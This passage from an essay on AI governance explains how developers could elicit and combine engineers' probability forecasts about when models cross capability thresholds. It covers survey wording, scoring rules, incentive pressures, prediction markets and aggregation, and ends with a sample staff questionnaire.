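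A developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which can be much more informative than "likely" or "unlikely". For example, it could estimate a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by June 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. It can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, including ones it produces with other companies, but it has to justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

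Regulators could score an estimate like that once the dates have passed, if the company defines the tier clearly enough for people to agree on whether a model has reached it. The four people who gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of replacing a junior researcher also made a forecast with a deadline, which passed in July. That forecast is hard to score because the result depends on what counts as a drop-in replacement, and Anthropic assessed a different threshold in August.

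Outsiders may not be able to score the European forecasts. Developers send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office itself will learn slowly how accurate the forecasts are, because each company reaches a given tier only once. It could compare forecasts from several companies, but if AI progresses faster than expected, most of the forecast dates will probably be too late for the same reason.

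## How to ask engineers for probabilities

A company that has to justify its forecasts to a regulator needs better answers from its engineers than "unlikely within three months". Researchers have tested most parts of a good procedure, but usually on volunteers, academics or employees answering questions about other subjects. We know little about how well these methods work on engineers judging their own employer's AI model.

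### Wording

Two questions that seem to mean the same thing can get very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in autumn 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation.

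| Machines could do, better and more cheaply | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult examples may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

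Anthropic asked its staff about replacing a junior researcher, which is a question about an occupation. If the same pattern holds, asking about the researcher's tasks would have produced less reassuring answers. Developers should probably ask both questions and publish the answers to each.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a probability or a year. Half of the researchers gave the probability that machines would do every task by certain years, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half gave the years by which the probability would reach certain levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within only 17 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. A developer with only 16 respondents can't easily split them into groups, but it can ask everyone both questions, some pages apart,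 and talk to people whose answers conflict.

People also need to know what their number stands for. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

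But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert is 60% sure that progress will be so rapid that everyone will choose that description, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. She could answer 100%, the most likely result, or 60%, the average. A colleague who feels certain that 23% of the panel will choose it would answer 23%. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

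Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI would be handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents could not answer "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that respondents who expected even slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panel members thought it had already arrived. Both sides have a point, but a questionnaire for engineers can avoid the argument by asking for the probability that one event will happen by a deadline, as decided by a named judge.

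### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public for comparison with its 2022 tournament, as its research director, Ezra Karger, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same group, 912 college graduates, to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X", and gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

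The two answers about extinction differ by a factor of 750,000. The institute had changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change mattered more. When it later removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

This doesn't show that the lower answers were better. Examples can pull people towards the wrong number, but they can also help. During the interview, Karger asked his host to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the chance of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

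Karger said the institute hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. Engineers are more used to numbers and would probably be harder to sway. But even an effect a thousandth as large could turn an answer of 1% into about 0.001%. Until someone tests this, a safety team shouldn't assume that an engineer who says 1% would reject 1 in 10,000.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, and suggests giving a number in more than one format. An engineer could therefore choose from a scale from "10,000 in 100,000 (10%)" to "1 in 100,000 (0.001%)", with familiar events marked along its length.

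Another option is to break a rare event into more likely steps. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity, recommends tree diagrams for this. If an engineer gives a 20% chance that a model can help with an attack, a 5% chance that someone capable then tries and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, the combined chance is 0.1%, and she never has to think about a number below 5%. But errors in the steps multiply, as they do in SaferAI's risk models. The organisers should also check that her answers are consistent, since the chance of an attack within three years can't be lower than the chance within the first year.

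### Rewarding honest answers

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which the score is just the probability a person gave to whatever happened. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 5% chance that a model will pass a dangerous test. If she reports 5%, her expected score is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. If she reports 0%, it rises to 0.95, so the rule gives her an incentive to hide a risk she believes in.

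The Brier score doesn't have this problem. If *p* is the probability she believes and *r* is the one she reports, her expected score is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change the last term. The squared term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, and lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting *p*.

However, the Brier score gives engineers very little reason to report probabilities near zero honestly. If the company pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), an engineer who rounds 5% down to 0% loses only $2.50 on average. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* therefore recommends a logarithmic score over the Brier score. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it is much more sensitive to small probabilities. Under the Brier score, saying 0.1% when the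 true chance is 1% lowers the expected payment by as much as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error lowers it by nearly 90 times as much as the second. Because the penalty for a wrong 0% is unlimited, a company that pays by this rule has to limit how extreme the answers can be.

The proposal argues against penalising underestimates of a danger more than overestimates, because doing so would mix forecasts with advocacy and make forecasters less credible. Some people favour the heavier penalty because underestimates do more damage, but the proposal's position seems right for developers too. A company that wants to be cautious can ask for honest probabilities and add safeguards when the probability of danger reaches 5% instead of 20%. If engineers exaggerate to be safe and managers then discount what they say, nobody else will know what the engineers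 believe.

### Pressure from employers and shares

Even a proper score gives an engineer only a weak incentive compared with her other interests. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a capability threshold, but says 5%. Under the Brier payment above, this lowers her expected payment by $62.50. If she owns $2 million in company shares and thinks an honest answer would lower their value by 0.01%, honesty would cost her $200.

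The pressure can also push answers up. News of a powerful model can raise the value of shares, and an employee worried about safety may exaggerate to get more safeguards. So an outsider can't correct for bias just by raising everyone's numbers.

Payment also fails to elicit honest forecasts when the event would make the money worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether her firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it survives. Her best strategy is to report no risk, whatever she believes. The same applies to forecasts of a catastrophe that would leave nobody to pay her.

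Anonymity should help, but a completely anonymous survey prevents the organisers from scoring people or asking them what they meant. An outside organisation could keep the names and give the company only the answers. It would need to leave out details such as job titles, because a job title and a start date may identify someone in a group of 16. No one has tested whether engineers would answer questions about thresholds differently under this arrangement.

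### When no outcome will arrive

Many of the most important questions will never have a known answer, but researchers have invented ways to reward people for honesty by comparing their answers with other people's.

In peer prediction, a person's payment depends on how well her answer predicts a colleague's. Suppose two engineers have separately tested a model. If one found it alarming, she should think it more likely that the other did too, so an honest report improves her chance of a match. But both can also match by always saying "no". In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers who played a simple version of this game repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who got a flat fee. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, which favoured the flat fee. But engineers at one company would find it even easier to coordinate,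 because they usually know which answer their employer expects.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to make such coordination harder. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose answers would become known, so that they could check accuracy. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring improved accuracy about as much as proper scoring did, compared with no reward. However, the participants under reciprocal scoring were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. As Lehmann points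 out, they may have treated the superforecasters' answer as nearly equivalent to the truth. Two groups of engineers might have less confidence in each other's answers.

In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

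Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack, and that information is the main reason to ask engineers. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% for a team of 50 and 59% for a team of five. But an engineer who knows about an unpublished test result should expect an outside group to miss it, so she would score better by ignoring it.

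Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. One of the more effective techniques is to tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how. In one experiment, people who were asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. A third group was also asked hypothetically but was told that a scoring system rewarded the truth, and they said 47%. But honesty doesn't always earn the most, and a company that misled its engineers about one safety survey could lose their trust in the next.

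A better option may be to check a few of the answers that are expensive to check. Lehmann notes that a proper score still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A developer could ask engineers how likely its model is to succeed at each of ten research projects, each a month long, then pick two at random and run them. Nobody would know in advance which two, so the engineers would have a reason to answer all ten honestly. This method is also untested on AI developers' staff, but it requires fewer assumptions than peer prediction because the reward depends on the projects' results rather than on what colleagues say.

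### Internal prediction markets

Some companies let employees bet on outcomes such as sales or whether a project will finish on time. A contract might pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of about 30%. Traders are anonymous in some of these markets, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third large company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets' forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's market was biased towards outcomes that were good for Google. The biases became smaller over time, as more experienced and successful traders bet against them.

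This evidence is among the most relevant available because the traders were employees forecasting their own company's results. At an AI developer, optimism could lead staff to overestimate how well a new model will score on a programming test and underestimate the chance that it will turn out to be dangerous.

Asking people for probabilities in a poll sometimes works better than running a market. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or to a poll with Brier scores to forecast 261 world events, and found that market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends polls because they tend to do better on questions that take months or years to resolve and make it easier to identify skilled forecasters. A market among 16 engineers would also have few trades,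 and it couldn't pay out on a question that nobody can settle.

### Seed questions an engineer could answer

Engineers can easily answer seed questions about test scores, because AI developers run so many tests. For example:

*On 14 March the evaluation team will run version 2 of this test on the new model, with the standard tools and ten attempts per task. What score are you 5% sure it will fall below? 50% sure? 95% sure?*

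The organisers need to record the answers before the run starts. They should also decide beforehand which tools and how many attempts to allow, and how to treat any cheating, or people could argue afterwards about which score counts. Nobody who can affect the result should make a forecast.

Twenty such questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence. If an engineer's 90% ranges are well calibrated and the results are independent, the chance that 15 or fewer of them contain the true score is about 4%. If her ranges contain the true score only half the time, the chance is 99%. But 20 tests of one model may all come out high for the same reason, so the organisers should spread the questions over several models.

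Whether skill at predicting scores carries over to catastrophic thresholds is much less clear. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the Good Judgment Project identified its superforecasters using questions that looked only a few weeks to several months ahead. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. Karger had expected something like this. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made much the same short-term forecasts, and he told 80,000 Hours that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right about the long term.

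Seed questions can't settle a dispute about long-term risk when both sides give the same answers to them, but they can still show that an engineer's ranges are far too narrow. If she is overconfident about next week's score, her claim that a catastrophe is impossible probably shouldn't get much weight. A good record on seed questions is weaker evidence, because she may have learned how test scores behave without learning anything about criminals or viruses.

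A developer could test how far skill at predicting benchmark scores extends to harder questions. Engineers could predict scores first, then the results of month-long projects graded by outsiders, and then those of uplift trials. If the engineers who predict scores well are no better than their colleagues at predicting the projects, there is little reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophes more.

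### Combining the answers

Suppose three engineers put the chance that a model has reached a threshold at 5%, 20% and 60%. There are several reasonable ways to combine their answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 28% |
| Median | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% |
| Weighted mean, with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 26.5% |

The mean suits cases where the engineers understand the problem differently and nobody knows who is right. If each of the three is equally likely to have the correct view, the overall probability is 28%. The mean's Brier score also can't be worse than the average of the engineers' own scores.

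The median is safer when someone may have misread the question. If the highest answer had been 95% instead of 60%, the median would still be 20%, while the mean would be 40%. But the median also stays the same however worried the most worried person is, even if she is the only one who has seen the model do something alarming.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three answers become 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0197, and its cube root is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. This method makes sense when people started from a similar base rate and differ in the strength of their evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. It also suits small probabilities, where estimates often differ by factors of ten.

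One extremely confident person can dominate the geometric mean of odds. If the first engineer said 0.01% instead of 5%, it would fall from 21% to 3%, while the mean would fall only to 27%. An answer of zero would make the whole result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which analyses forecasts from the 2022 tournament, left out answers of zero before combining the rest. This avoids the arithmetic problem but excludes the least worried people. A questionnaire that lets people choose "less than 1 in 100,000" is better than one that accepts zero.

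Unequal weights make sense only when the organisers can base them on each person's record, such as the results on seed questions that Cooke's method uses. Weights based on seniority or confidence would probably make the combined forecast worse.

The choice of method matters most when the company has promised to act at a certain probability. If it must add safeguards at 25%, the mean and the weighted mean reach that threshold, but the median and the geometric mean of odds do not. The company should therefore choose the method before it sees any answers. It should also publish the individual answers, because a single figure of 20% would hide the serious disagreement between 5%, 20% and 60%.

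### Who should do what

Engineers can contribute to a forecast without giving a probability. For example, an engineer may know that most of a model's failures came from a tool her team has since repaired. If she reports this, other people can check it, and it is useful even if she is badly calibrated. She can also explain how a failure happens and what would have to change for the model to succeed.

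Forecasters with good records can then supply base rates. They might look up how often fixing a tool has led to a large improvement, or how often a model that staff called "nearly there" got there within three months. They can also turn the engineers' reasons into probabilities. In the laboratory trial with beginners, the virologists overestimated success rates but came closest on how much AI would help, so specialists may be more reliable on some parts of a question than on others.

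*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* predicts much the same division, with specialists better at identifying warning signs and superforecasters better at giving probabilities. It gives even odds that mixed teams would beat teams of only one kind. These are hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown that the division works inside an AI company.

Outsiders should run the procedure because they don't need the model to pass. They can write neutral questions, choose whom to interview, keep the respondents' names and publish the answers. Engineers should review the draft questions to catch any about the wrong tools or tests, but they should not approve the results.

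### A sample questionnaire

The questionnaire below is designed to avoid the features METR objected to in the Opus 4.6 survey, including its leading introduction, its lowest answer option of "<50%" and its one-sided follow-up. The questionnaire has not been tested as a whole, so a developer should first try it on a few people and ask them what they thought each question meant.

The organisers invite a random sample of technical staff and a group of heavy users, whose answers they report separately. Before sending out the survey, they choose how to combine the answers. Afterwards, they use the same script to interview everyone, or a random selection that includes people who gave high and low answers. They publish the answers from before and after the interviews, and record missing answers as missing.

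**Staff forecasts about model M**

*An outside organisation runs this survey and will not give your name to your employer. Please answer from your own knowledge. You can answer "don't know" to any question.*

1. When did you first get access to M? About how many hours have you used it, and with which tools? Which subjects do you know professionally?
2. For each of the 20 scheduled tests listed, what score are you 5%, 50% and 95% sure that M will fall below?
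3. What is the hardest piece of work you have seen M complete without help? What is the easiest you have seen it fail, and why did it fail?
4. Suppose M, with the best tools the company has today, received all the work that a typical entry-level researcher here did last quarter. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that an outside judge would accept at least 90% of M's work without corrections?
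5. What would your answer to question 4 be with the best tools you expect the company to have in three months? Please describe the improvements you are assuming.
6. By what date do you think a model here will have a 10% chance of passing the test in question 4? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? You can answer "never".
7. Suppose the company's researchers lost all AI assistance for the next three months. What percentage of their expected progress would they still make? Give a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and say how sure you are that the true figure lies between the low and high ones.
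8. Imagine 100,000 situations like today's, in each of which the company releases M with its current safeguards. In how many would someone use M to cause at least 50 deaths within a year? Choose a point on the scale, which runs from "less than 1 (under 0.001%)" to "more than 10,000 (over 10%)" and marks everyday risks along its length.
9. What could somebody show you within a month that would most raise your answer to question 4? What would most lower it?
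10. Did you feel that your employer or colleagues would prefer a particular answer to any of these questions? If so, which question, and which answer?
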